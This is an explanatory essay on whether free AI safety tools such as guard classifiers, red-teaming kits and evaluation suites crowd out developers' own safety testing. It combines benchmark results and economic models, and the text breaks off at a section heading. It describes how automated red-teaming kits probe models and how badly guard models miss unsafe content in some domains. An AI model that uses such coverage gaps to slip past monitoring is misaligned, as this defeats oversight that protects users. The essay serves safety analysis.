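# Do free AI safety tools displace developers' own safety work?

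## What are off-the-shelf safety tools, and what do they leave undone?

An off-the-shelf safety tool is a safety product for AI systems that one organisation makes and others can use with little change. Meta, Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and OpenAI all give such tools away. The best-known kind is the guard model, a classifier that reads the messages entering or leaving an AI system and labels them safe or unsafe. A ten-person company about to launch a chatbot for tenants in dispute with their landlords could have an engineer install a free guard model in an afternoon. It could instead spend several weeks testing what the chatbot tells people, which would probably delay the launch.

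There are two rival predictions about what the company does once the guard model is running. The first is crowding out, in which the availability of a free tool causes a developer to do less safety work of its own. The weeks of testing now seem unnecessary, and the chatbot gets less scrutiny than it would have if the free tool had never existed. The second is crowding in, in which the free tool causes the developer to do more. On this prediction, the company was never going to spend those weeks testing. Before running a first test, a developer has to learn what to look for and set up the software, and for ten people with a launch date, that initial work may be the whole obstacle. A free tool reduces it, the first results reveal something worrying, and the company ends up doing more safety work than it otherwise would have.

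Makers of free tools tend to expect the second outcome. NVIDIA says on the home page of *garak*, its free program for testing large language models (LLMs), that it aims to "lift the LLM security poverty line". Microsoft (2024) wrote, when announcing its own testing kit, that sharing such resources "raises all boats". Both companies were describing their own products, and neither gave figures on how much testing adopters went on to do. Nobody seems to have measured the effect directly for guard models. The evidence on the tools themselves is much better, and it gives a fair idea of how much work remains for a developer who spends only an afternoon on them.

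The question matters most for smaller developers, which build models or AI products without the safety staff and budget of a frontier laboratory (one of the few companies that train the most capable models).

### One message through a guard model

The four main kinds of free safety tools are guard models, red-teaming kits, evaluation suites and published policies. Guard models are the easiest to mistake for a complete solution, because they run inside the live product and visibly block content.

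A company can place a guard before its product's main model, after it, or both. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran in partnership with NVIDIA, gives the reasons for each position. A guard on the input stops a bad request before the company pays to run the main model on it. A guard on the output catches harmful answers to innocent-looking requests.

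Meta's Llama Guard 4, a typical example, has 12 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics processor. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the full procedure for using it. Suppose a tenant writes to a chatbot, "My landlord has kept my deposit. What should I file with the court?" Before the chatbot sees this message, the application pastes it into a fixed template for Llama Guard. The template contains, in order, an instruction to check the user's messages, a list of unsafe categories, the conversation, and instructions on the form of the verdict.

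The list has fourteen categories, numbered S1 to S14: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex crimes, child exploitation, defamation, specialized advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, self-harm, sexual content, elections, and code interpreter abuse (attacks on the environment where a model runs code). The set of harms a guard model is built to recognise is called its harm taxonomy. The developer can leave just the category names in the template or add a paragraph defining each one.

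Llama Guard then writes "safe" or "unsafe" on one line and, if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories on a second. The tenant's question would presumably pass, so the application forwards it to the chatbot. Once the chatbot has drafted a reply, the application calls Llama Guard again, with both the question and the reply in the template, to classify only the reply.

Meta defines category S6 to cover any content that "contains specialized financial, medical, or legal advice". A useful reply to this tenant is specialized legal advice. If Llama Guard applies the definition as written, it will label the reply "unsafe", "S6", even though the company's product exists to give such advice.

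Mozilla.ai publishes a software library that gives many guard models a common interface. Its documentation page *Llama Guard*, which covers version 3, shows that the developer needs to write only one call, with the user's message as input. The call returns a true-or-false field and a list of category codes, but no score to show how close the decision was. The developer's own code must then block the message, show a stock refusal, alert a person or continue anyway. For the tenants' chatbot, someone also has to decide whether to delete S6, rewrite it, or ignore that code while acting on the other thirteen. Meta's template permits such edits, but an engineer in a hurry may not notice that one is needed until complaints arrive.

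Llama Guard's rivals include Google's ShieldGemma, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, NVIDIA's Nemotron safety models, IBM's Granite Guardian, and WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). All of these are open-weight models, so anyone can download, run and change their trained parameters. Their taxonomies differ, with four categories in ShieldGemma and twenty-three in one of the Nemotron models. The two models in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* instead apply a policy that the developer supplies. However, in the tests of *SafePyramid* (2026), guards of this configurable type did well only on the simplest policies.

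The licence is free, but the company still pays for the computing. Artificial Analysis points out that a guard adds delay and cost to every message it screens.

### Kits, test suites and written policies

Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses, and a red-teaming kit automates the repetitive part. The garak scanner uses probes to send test messages to a system and detectors to check the replies for signs of failure, according to NVIDIA's *Garak Reference Documentation*. NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* gives a count of more than 190 probes, for weaknesses that include data leakage and made-up facts. The probes work on anything from a bare model to a finished application.

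With Microsoft's kit, PyRIT, a specialist picks a type of harm and supplies some starting prompts. A language model writes more, PyRIT sends them to the system under test, and a scoring engine grades each reply. The grade shapes the next prompt. Microsoft reports that in one exercise on a Copilot product, its team generated several thousand prompts and scored the results in "hours instead of weeks". The time saving was large, but the team were specialists who already knew which harm they were looking for. Microsoft says PyRIT does not replace manual red-teaming; it points to likely trouble spots, which a person then investigates.

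Promptfoo, a third kit, also handles evaluation. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would buy the company behind Promptfoo. OpenAI said that over 25 percent of Fortune 500 companies use Promptfoo's tools, and Promptfoo has promised to keep maintaining the open-source version. The Fortune 500 figure is good evidence of demand, but it can't be relied on for ten-person companies.

An evaluation suite is a fixed set of test inputs and a method for scoring the outputs, so that two models, or two versions of the same model, can be compared. Meta offers a free suite called CyberSecEval as part of its *Llama Protections*. It measures, among other things, how often a model writes insecure code, agrees to help with a cyberattack, and refuses harmless requests that look suspicious. XSTest, an academic suite, focuses on these mistaken refusals, with 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words and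 200 unsafe ones for contrast.

Published policies define what an AI system should refuse, usually with examples, and other developers can copy them. Llama Guard's category list can serve as one. Artificial Analysis published another, which it wrote for its tests of gpt-oss-safeguard using a structure that OpenAI had published. It is about a page long, names nine groups of violations, exempts "benign mentions" of sensitive subjects in education, news or fiction, and gives rulings on six sample messages. The tenants' company could adopt it in a minute and would then have a written safety policy, but it would not mention landlords.

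### The parts that depend on the product

A developer's own safety work is the red-teaming, evaluation and policy writing that it does, or pays others to do, on its product. Each free tool does some of this work and leaves the rest undone.

Policy has to come first, because nobody can test for failures before someone has decided what a failure is. *Shieldstral* (2026), a paper on a guard model that takes its criteria from the operator, points out that material appropriate in a cybersecurity research tool could do serious harm on a mental-health support platform, yet most guard models label it identically in both places. Meta says much the same about its own tools, advising developers to filter according to their own content guidelines for their intended use and audience, and warning that "there is no one-size-fits-all guardrail detection to prevent all risks". So a developer needs a policy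 to use the free filter, and may not have one. The company behind the tenants' chatbot would have to decide how far legal advice may go before the chatbot sends people to a lawyer, and what it should say to someone who mentions suicide after an eviction notice. Llama Guard has a self-harm category and may well flag such a message, but the company still has to decide which helpline to offer, and in which country.

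In red-teaming, the kits help most with running many tests and least with deciding what to test. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) drew on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's red team. Their first lesson is to work out what a system can do and where people will use it, and to plan tests around the harm that could result. The same language model carries far more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing. They also stress that a model is only one component of a product, so tests of the model alone may find problems that never arise in the real system and may miss problems in the databases and other software around it.

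Suppose the tenants' chatbot can open the documents that users upload. Its worst failure might be showing one tenant another tenant's lease. A guard model reads only the text of a message, so it can't tell whose lease a paragraph came from. An engineer who knows how the company stores its files could design a test for this failure and run it the same day, possibly using garak or PyRIT.

Evaluation measures how often a known failure happens, while red-teaming looks for failures that nobody has listed yet, a distinction Bullwinkel and colleagues insist on. A benchmark measures harms that somebody has already defined, so a good score doesn't show that a system is safe from new harms or from harms specific to one setting. For the tenants' company, the obvious danger is a polite, confident reply that gets a filing deadline wrong and causes someone to lose their case. Only two of Llama Guard's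 categories, defamation and elections, concern whether a statement is true. Promptfoo could run three hundred tenants' questions through the chatbot every night, but someone who knows housing law would still have to write down the right answers.

Some content, such as threats, sexual material involving children and instructions for weapons, is unacceptable in nearly any product. A shared classifier for this content can save thousands of companies from each building a poor one. How much it helps depends on how well it works.

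### How much guard models catch

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 open guard models on 79,331 English-language samples, of which 43,393 were unsafe. Its main measure was recall, the share of unsafe samples that a guard flags. Recall ranged from 15.8 percent, for a small classifier trained only on hate speech, to 84.0 percent, for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. The table gives recall for the guard models named above, along with precision, the share of a guard's flags that are correct.

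| Guard model | Maker | Parameters | Harm categories | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 4 billion | 10 | 84.0% | 68.8% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | NVIDIA | 8 billion | 23 | 77.3% | 74.9% |
| WildGuard | Ai2 | 7 billion | 13 | 73.8% | 72.9% |
| Granite Guardian | IBM | 8 billion | set by user | 68.8% | 76.8% |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 2 billion | 4 | 45.5% | 82.2% |
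| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12 billion | 14 | 33.3% | 78.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20 billion | set by user | 24.9% | 80.7% |

Larger models were not reliably better, and neither were models from well-known companies. Taken at face value, the results mean that a company using Llama Guard 4 would let two thirds of unsafe messages through.

That reading is probably too harsh. About 85 percent of the samples come from a single dataset, RealToxicityPrompts, which was labeled by an automatic scorer for toxic language. Much of what counts as unsafe there is profanity or harassment, and Llama Guard has no category for either. It caught 22 percent of the unsafe samples in that dataset and 92 percent of those in HarmBench, a much smaller collection of plainly harmful requests. The low overall figure therefore reflects, in good part, a mismatch between what Meta built the model to detect and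 what the test counted as unsafe. Still, a company that wants to keep abusive language out of its chatbot and installs Llama Guard without reading its fourteen categories will get a detection rate close to 22 percent.

A tool's performance also depends on its settings. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", besides safe and unsafe, and Harsh and colleagues counted it as unsafe. Had they counted it as safe, recall would have fallen from 84.0 to 46.8 percent and the model would have dropped from first place to tenth. But by their figures, the strict setting wrongly flagged about 46 percent of the safe samples. Many of those samples may be borderline, so the error rate should be lower on ordinary traffic. Somebody at the company still has to choose between the two settings, and ought to look at some real messages first.

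Results from one test also carry over badly to another. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on prompts in English and Chinese, and on four models' replies to them. OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 score (which combines recall and precision) of 87 percent on those prompts, but 38 percent in the comparison by Harsh and colleagues. The guards in *TRACE* also did worse on replies, which Harsh and colleagues did not test. Average F1 was about 76 percent for prompts, 71 percent for final answers and 66 percent for the intermediate reasoning that some models write out before answering.

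Results are more uneven when the rules come from a specific field. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 150 real policy documents from eight domains, including finance, law, education and human resources. It extracted over a thousand rules and used language models to write messages that broke each rule, plus harmless messages on the same topics. Llama Guard 4 caught 76 percent of violations in cybersecurity, 66 percent in law, 23 percent in education, and 3.4 percent of violations of rules drawn from the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The smallest ShieldGemma caught none in finance or law. IBM's 3-billion-parameter Granite Guardian was far steadier, catching between 55 and 90 percent in every domain. Because language models wrote the test messages, real violations may look different. A guard with four categories was also not designed to enforce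 financial regulation, but a developer that treats the guard as its safety programme is in effect using it that way.

Newer versions are not reliably better, either. Recall on the GDPR rules fell from 60 percent for Llama Guard 2 to 25 percent for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and 3.4 percent for Llama Guard 4. Over the same three versions, recall on social-media messaging rose from 36 to 49 to 55 percent. A company that handles personal data and upgraded with each release would have lost nearly all of the GDPR coverage it had with Llama Guard 2, and would have found out only by rerunning its own test set.

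Users care about total protection, which comes from the tool and the developer's own work together. Crowding out reduces the developer's own safety work by definition, but it can still increase total protection. Suppose the tenants' company would have tested for three weeks but, with a guard model installed, tests for one. If it would have spent the two lost weeks checking for threats and abuse, a well-chosen guard probably does that job better, because it screens every message, and the tenants are better off. If it would have spent them checking court deadlines and who can see whose lease, the guard replaces none of that work and the tenants are worse off, even though the company has added a safety tool. If the company was never going to test anything, the tenants gain whatever the guard catches.

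## When does a free tool replace a developer's own work?

A company that cuts its testing from three weeks to one because it has installed a guard model may be acting sensibly, but its users may also be worse off. A small economic model of a single developer helps to distinguish these cases.

Let e be the protection a developer gets from its own safety work and g the protection it gets from a free tool, measured in the same units. Each unit of e costs the developer c. The developer gains B(e + g) from having fewer complaints, lawsuits and lost customers, and each extra unit of protection adds less benefit than the one before. The developer chooses e to maximize B(e + g) − ce.

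The developer keeps adding work for as long as the next unit brings in more than c. Call s* the level at which the two are equal, so that B′(s*) = c, where B′ is the gain from one more unit. The developer wants s* units in total and doesn't care where they come from. The tool supplies g of them, so the developer does the rest:

e* = max(0, s* − g)

Suppose the tenants' company wants 10 units of protection. With no tool, it does 10 units of work itself. With a tool worth 4 units it does 6, and with a tool worth 10 it does none. Each unit from the tool replaces a unit of the company's own work, which is complete crowding out. As long as the tool is worth 10 units or less, total protection stays at 10, so the tenants neither gain nor lose, and the company gets the whole benefit as saved testing costs.

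### Why displacement may be only partial

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) derives the same formula from a more detailed description of the AI market. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a customer chatbot. Both the provider and the firms can pay for extra safety training data. The firms' own data suits their products better, so n examples from the provider replace only n^ρ of a firm's own, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is one half, 10,000 of the provider's examples replace 100 of the firm's. A firm that would have collected 300 examples without the provider's data then collects 200, and if the provider supplies 90,000, the firm collects none.

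In this model, total safety investment never falls when the provider does more. If the provider has enough customers, it can also profit from doing so much that the firms do nothing, because each of its examples helps every customer at once. The maker of a guard model has a similar advantage of scale. But unlike the maker of a free tool, Tsoy's provider recovers part of its spending by charging for access. The model also covers only everyday failures, such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, and excludes open-weight models, which are left for later work.

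Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) found no displacement in a rather similar setting, which they model as a game in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. A general-purpose developer brings a model to some level of safety, and a specialist then adapts it and can make it safer. In the simplest version of the game, with no regulation, the specialist adds the same amount of safety however safe the model already is.

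The two papers disagree because they make different assumptions about what an extra unit of safety is worth and what it costs. In Tsoy's model, each extra unit is worth less than the last, while a unit of the firm's own work always costs the same. Laufer and colleagues assume that revenue rises linearly with safety, so the specialist's next unit adds as much revenue to a safe AI model as to an unsafe one. The specialist stops adding safety because the cost of its additions rises with the square of their size.

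Both results are special cases of one formula. Let b be the rate at which the value of an extra unit of safety falls as total safety rises, and k the rate at which the cost of an extra unit of the developer's own work rises as it does more. When the tool improves slightly, the developer cuts its own work by b/(b + k) of the improvement. If k is zero, it cuts its work by the full improvement, as in Tsoy's model, and if b is zero, it cuts nothing. If b and k are equal, half the improvement reaches users.

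Nobody seems to have estimated either rate for AI developers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market. Testing probably has some diminishing returns, since the first days tend to turn up the most obvious failures. It is therefore reasonable to assume some displacement by default for harms that the tool actually covers.

A legal minimum brings back full displacement, even in the model of Laufer and colleagues. If the law requires more than the specialist would have chosen, the specialist adds only what is missing, so each unit supplied upstream reduces its contribution by one unit. The upstream developer can exploit this by contributing less. With an even split of revenue and every cost set to 1, each side contributes 0.25 under their formulas when there is no law, for a total of 0.5. If the law makes only the specialist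 responsible for bringing the total to at least 0.49, the upstream developer does best by contributing nothing, and the total drops to 0.49.

### Safety as a public good

Economists first studied this kind of displacement in public goods, which benefit everybody regardless of who pays. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, concluded that moving income from one contributor to another doesn't change the total they give voluntarily, even if one of them cares much more about the public good than the other. If $100 moves from Ann to Bob, Ann gives $100 less and Bob gives $100 more.

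Warr proved the result by adding up the contributors' budgets. Each contributor's spending on private goods depends only on prices and the total amount of the public good, so the combined budget depends on their total income but not on how it is divided among them. Moving income between contributors therefore can't change the total provided. The result requires that Ann and Bob were both already contributing, and that Ann was giving at least $100. It also requires a single public good, and Warr showed that the argument doesn't carry over directly to two or more.

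In *On the private provision of public goods*, Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) extended the result and used it to study how far government provision crowds out private giving. If a government taxes contributors $100 each and spends the money on the public good, they can each give $100 less and end up where they started. Larger transfers change the total amount provided, because they change who contributes.

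A free safety tool differs from this case because its users have not paid for it. In *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) set out a version of the theory in which a contribution from someone else affects a contributor exactly as extra income would. If someone else contributes $100, a person might want $10 more of the public good and $90 more of everything else, so they would cut their own contribution by $90. Profit-seeking companies have less reason to behave like this, because more cash does not make an extra week of testing more profitable. The one-for-one result is therefore the better guide for them.

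Much of this theory fits AI developers badly. When the tenants' company tests its chatbot on court deadlines, it protects its own users and hardly anyone else's. The theory also assumes a single public good, but protection comes in many kinds. And many smaller developers presumably do no safety work, which makes them non-contributors. Faias and colleagues explain that neutrality fails once non-contributors are involved.

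*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that a company bears the full cost of checking its AI systems, while others also benefit from the resulting precedents, software and safety knowledge. For example, ten companies that run legal chatbots would all benefit from a shared set of housing-law questions with correct answers, but each has a reason to wait for another to write it. A free evaluation suite could fill that gap without displacing much work, because the companies were doing little of it anyway.

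Laboratory experiments suggest that people cut back less than the theory implies. In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, Andreoni taxed some subjects to fund a public good and found that they cut their voluntary contributions by less than the tax. He took this as evidence that people get some private benefit from giving. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision*, an experiment on Warr's theorem, found that redistribution left total contributions unchanged, as predicted, but that individuals adjusted their contributions by less than predicted. Engineers may also get some satisfaction from testing their own product, but this probably matters less when a manager with a launch date sets their priorities.

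### When the tool and the developer's work need each other

So far we have assumed that a unit of work from the tool is as good as a unit of the developer's own. Hal Varian, who co-wrote the 1986 paper, later dropped that assumption in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. He considered systems whose reliability depends on the effort of several people, and used the example of a city wall to distinguish three cases. Under "total effort", the wall's strength depends on the sum of what the builders do. Under "weakest link", it depends on the wall's lowest point. Under "best shot", there are several walls and only the highest matters.

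The one-developer model above is a total-effort model. When two people share such a system, the one with more to gain relative to cost does all the work and the other does none. The same happens in the best-shot case. In the weakest-link case, each person matches the other's effort up to the level they would want anyway. A developer's own work is therefore the smaller of g and s*, so it rises with the tool until it reaches s*. If the tool improves from 4 to 6, a developer that wants 10 also raises its own work from 4 to 6, so the tool crowds in the developer's work one for one.

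Both patterns could appear in the same product. If the company behind the tenants' chatbot has already built a filter for threats and abuse, a good guard model makes most of it redundant, and the company will sensibly stop maintaining it. But checking that the chatbot gives accurate court deadlines has little value while it insults tenants, because they will stop using it however good its legal advice is. A guard model that stops the insults could make that checking worthwhile.

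Varian's account of how two people respond to each other applies less well here. Both of his people lose if the system fails, and each chooses effort with the other in mind. He shows that when one of them moves first in a total-effort system, reliability is the same or lower, because the first mover may hold back and leave the job to the second. NVIDIA moved before the tenants' company, since garak already exists. But NVIDIA loses almost nothing when this chatbot gets a deadline wrong, and it did not hold back on garak in the hope that ten people would test harder. A smaller developer takes the strength of the tool as given. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that adding redundancy, such as a second employee who can do the same job, can make a system less reliable because each person relies on the other. This result also applies less well, for the same reason. A guard model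 works the same whether or not the company employs a tester, though the tester may work less hard because of the guard model.

The best-known argument that outside help can increase a company's own effort comes from research on innovation. Economists had usually expected a firm to do less research when it could use its competitors' findings, or when they could use its findings. Cohen and Levinthal (1989) argued in *Innovation and Learning* that such leakage can encourage research, because firms also do research to understand what others have discovered. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) looked more closely at a firm's ability to recognise valuable outside knowledge, take it in and use it, which they called absorptive capacity. A firm gets this ability largely from already knowing something about the subject.

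They tested the idea on American manufacturing in the 1970s, comparing the research spending of 1,719 business units with research managers' views on which outside sources mattered in their industries. Spending tended to be highest where useful knowledge came from universities, followed by government laboratories, materials suppliers and equipment suppliers, although not every step in that ranking was statistically significant. In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms spent more on research where more knowledge leaked to competitors. *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, by Aghion and Jaravel, later applied the idea to questions such as why some countries catch up with richer ones and others fall behind.

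Cohen and Levinthal explain the ranking by ease of use, which makes it relevant to safety tools. University research is general, so a firm needs its own experts to benefit from it, while equipment arrives already adapted to the buyer's needs. They wrote that in the extreme case, where anyone can use outside knowledge without expertise, a firm's own research adds nothing to its ability to absorb that knowledge. A guard model that returns "safe" or "unsafe" after one line of code is close to that extreme. Microsoft's published lessons from red-teaming are much more like university research, and a team that has tried to break its own chatbot will learn far more from them than a team that hasn't.

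This suggests that free knowledge is more likely to crowd in safety work than free appliances are. This is only an analogy, though, because Cohen and Levinthal studied large manufacturers that did research to sell better products, and most already had research departments. They also suggested that a firm may need some minimum of expertise before outside knowledge affects its spending. Many smaller AI developers may be below that minimum.

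### Cheaper tests and the cost of starting

A red-teaming kit makes the developer's own tests cheaper but protects nobody by itself, so in the model it lowers c and leaves g at zero. Suppose a unit of the developer's own work costs 1 and, once s units of protection are in place, one more is worth 3 − s/5. The developer then wants 10 units, as before. If a kit halves the cost of a unit, the developer wants 12.5 units and does all of them itself.

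The developer's own work now provides a quarter more protection, but its spending on that work has fallen from 10 to 6.25. A survey of budgets or hours would therefore show crowding out, while a survey of how many weaknesses the team had found and fixed would probably show crowding in. Microsoft's report that PyRIT reduced weeks of work to hours is consistent with either result.

A developer must pay a starting cost before it runs its first test, and this cost can produce much larger swings in how much of its own work it does. The developer will pay it only if the net gain from its own work covers it. In the numerical example, that gain, before subtracting the starting cost, is (10 − g)²/10. This is 10 with no tool and 3.6 with a tool worth 4, because the tool has already dealt with the most valuable part.

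Suppose the starting cost is 5 and the tool does nothing to reduce it. Without the tool, the developer pays the 5 and does 10 units of work. With the tool, the developer would still have to pay 5 to do its own work but would gain only 3.6, so it does none, and total protection falls from 10 to 4. The developer is better off and its users are much worse off, even though nobody made a mistake. The danger is greatest for new companies and new products, because a team that has already learned how to test and set up its software has paid most of the starting cost and has less reason to stop.

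Now suppose the starting cost is 12, so the developer does nothing without a tool. If the tool brings this cost down to 3, the developer pays it, does 6 units of work and reaches a total of 10. If the tool brings it down only to 5, the developer still does nothing and relies on the tool's 4 units. A tool that supplies a lot of protection therefore has to cut the starting cost a lot before the developer does any work of its own, while a kit that supplies none only has to bring it below 10. This makes NVIDIA's hope of lifting a "poverty line" more plausible for garak than for its guard models.

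### Safeguards that customers can see but not judge

The model also assumes that the developer gains from real protection, but often it gains only from what customers notice. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) simulated what economists call a "market for lemons", where buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Users often can't tell whether an AI system is broadly reliable before they commit to it, and some of the bad systems in the simulation scored well on external tests. Even a simple badge could reduce harmful adoption, provided that low-accuracy labels reliably identified the bad systems. A notice on a website that a chatbot runs Llama Guard doesn't distinguish good systems from bad ones, because any developer can add Llama Guard in an afternoon.

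Suppose a housing charity will recommend a company's chatbot to tenants only if the company can show that it has some kind of safeguard. The cheapest option used to be a testing programme that provided 10 units of protection, though the company would have chosen only 5 without the charity's requirement. Then a free guard model that provides 4 units becomes available and satisfies the charity. The company replaces the testing programme with the guard model and adds one unit of its own, so total protection falls from 10 to 5. The charity would have no reason to object, because it would see a safeguard in place both before and after the change.

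A company wants less protection than its users need whenever other people bear part of the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI-generated intimate images made without consent, which hurt the people depicted. It says that companies have weaker incentives to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. In the numerical example, if only half the harm falls on the developer, the protection it wants falls from 10 units to 5. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes the extreme case, in which a company that bears none of the harm does no checking. However, according to the 2025 edition of the safety report, a risky release can damage a company's reputation and, over the long term, give it stronger reasons to invest in safety. That depends on customers learning what went wrong, and a tenant who loses a case may never find out that the deadline was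 the problem.

### A hundred developers

Developers won't all respond to a free tool in the same way. Suppose that 20 of 100 developers do safety work worth 10 units each and the other 80 do none. The 20 have 95 percent of the users, split equally among them, and the 80 split the other 5 percent equally. All 100 then install a free tool worth 4 units.

In outcome A, the 20 developers follow the simple formula and cut their own work to 6 units. In outcome B, they stop their own work altogether. In outcome C, none of them cuts its own work, and 30 of the other 80 developers each start doing 5 units of work.

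| | Developers doing own work | Own work | Total protection across developers | Average protection per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 20 | 200 | 200 | 9.5 |
| A: the 20 cut back | 20 | 120 | 520 | 9.7 |
| B: the 20 stop | 0 | 0 | 400 | 4.0 |
| C: nobody cuts, 30 start | 50 | 350 | 750 | 13.6 |

Outcome C is better than having no tool on every measure. Whether A and B are better depends on what is counted. In outcome A, developers' own work falls by 40 percent, but no user is worse off. Protection stays at 10 for customers of the 20 developers and rises from 0 to 4 for everybody else. In outcome B, total protection across developers doubles while the average user's protection falls by more than half, because the total counts a developer with a handful of users as much as one with millions. A tool maker that counted installations would get 100 in all three outcomes.

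Under outcome B, the 5 percent of users whose developers did nothing before gain 4 units, and the other 95 percent lose 6. Outcome B would raise the average if the 20 careful developers had less than 40 percent of the users.

The average gain in outcome A also disappears if just one of the 20 developers stops altogether. If the other 19 cut back to 6, average protection is then about 9.4, below where it started. So when careful developers have most of the users, a study that found only mild displacement on average could miss the few cases that determine whether protection rises or falls.

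Outcome A requires only that the tool and a developer's own work be interchangeable. Outcome B requires something more, such as a starting cost that the tool doesn't remove or customers who are satisfied by any safeguard. Outcome C has the strictest requirements. The tool must cover different harms from those the 20 were working on, since otherwise they would cut back, and it must also make starting much cheaper for the 30. A guard model could plausibly cover different harms, and a testing kit could plausibly make starting cheaper, but a single tool seems less likely to do both.

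### Efficient outsourcing and harmful displacement

When a developer does less of its own safety work, the change is efficient outsourcing if the tool does the dropped work at least as well, so that users are no less protected than before. It is harmful displacement if the developer drops work that the tool doesn't replace. Outcome A is outsourcing and outcome B is displacement, although the developer does less of its own work in both.

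Whether a free tool replaces a developer's own work or leaves a gap depends more on the specific harm than on the developer. In POLY-GUARD's tests, Llama Guard 4 caught most violations of rules from the legal field but almost none of rules drawn from the GDPR. A company that relied on it instead of its own checks could therefore replace its legal check fairly well but have almost nothing in place of its GDPR check.

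Developers can also misjudge how much protection the tool provides. A company that wants 10 units of protection and believes its guard provides 4 will do 6 units of its own work. If the guard really provides 1, the company ends up with 7 units, 3 short of its target, because it overestimated the guard by 3. It can discover the error only by testing the guard on its own traffic, which is the sort of work people install a guard to avoid. Experiments with practitioners would be better than theory at showing whether developers then treat the guard as a formality.

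Even when a free tool replaces all of a developer's own safety work, users can be better off if the developer wanted very little protection. Suppose it wanted 2 units and gets a tool worth 4. It stops its own work, and its users' protection doubles. Free tools may therefore do the most good among the least careful developers and the most harm among careful ones, whose users lose 6 units if a tool worth 4 replaces work worth 10. This assumes the product stays the same, but a developer might instead release a more dangerous one because the safeguard makes the risk seem acceptable, a response known as risk compensation.

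Some of the harm may take years to show. Cohen and Levinthal argued that a firm can't buy certain expertise and put it to use quickly, because that expertise consists of knowing how the particular firm works and what it needs. They also described "lockout", in which a firm that neglects a fast-moving field early on may fail to recognise later developments that should change its mind, and catching up becomes more expensive the longer it waits. This may happen to a company that has relied on a guard model since its first product. When its tenants begin uploading leases, nobody on its staff has ever tried to make the chatbot reveal someone else's file, and it may not occur to any of them to try.

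## Can risk rise although no one does less safety work?

Suppose the company behind the tenants' chatbot installs a guard model and keeps all three weeks of its own testing. Its manager feels reassured and releases a feature the company had been holding back, which lets tenants upload their leases. The guard hasn't displaced any testing, but the tenants may be in more danger because it can't keep one tenant's lease out of another's chat.

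*Notes on risk compensation* (Philip Trammell, 2024) distinguishes this response, called risk compensation, from crowding out. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) also distinguishes it from moral hazard, where people take more risk because somebody else will bear the harm. If a manager releases the lease feature because the chatbot seems safer, that is risk compensation, but releasing it because customers will blame Meta for any failure is moral hazard.

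### Seat belts and racing drivers

Most of the evidence on risk compensation comes from cars. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to mandatory safety devices by driving more dangerously. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without the devices. Peltzman concluded that drivers' behaviour and other offsets had cancelled virtually all of that gain, with some lives saved inside cars and more pedestrians killed.

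Later studies found effects of different sizes. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) also found some compensation, but the engineering benefits seemed far larger. *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) used data on individual drivers to study airbags and antilock brakes. Safety-conscious drivers were more likely to acquire these devices, yet the devices had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. The paper attributes this to drivers using the extra safety to make faster trips.

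Seat belt laws provide a longer record. Under a primary law, American police can stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, while under a secondary law they can issue a fine only after stopping the driver for something else. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) replicated a 2003 study by Cohen and Einav and extended its data to cover 1983 to 2019. It found that primary laws were associated with 5 to 9 percent fewer deaths among people in vehicles. It also examined deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, who aren't protected by a driver's belt and would be expected to die more often if belted drivers became careless. Most estimates showed no increase in these deaths, but a few did, including some that gave more weight to populous states.

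Peltzman now calls the 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" in Chicago Booth's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*. He says that his critics accept the basic theory and dispute only how large the response is in particular cases. The safest reading of this evidence seems to be that ordinary drivers partly compensate.

Racing drivers may compensate much more. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, estimated that drivers drove more recklessly as their cars became safer. On average, safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged.

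Some common research methods can't detect compensation at all, according to Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*. Crash tests suggested that seat belts cut the risk of a fatal accident by 45 percent, but a crash-test dummy doesn't drive faster because it is wearing a belt. Police accident reports have a different gap, since they omit everyone who avoided a crash. (The 45 percent isn't directly comparable with the 5 to 9 percent for primary laws, because a law changes the habits of only some drivers.)

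A guard model's benchmark score is much like a crash-test result, because the developer's next release is not part of the test.

### How extra safety can lower the odds of survival

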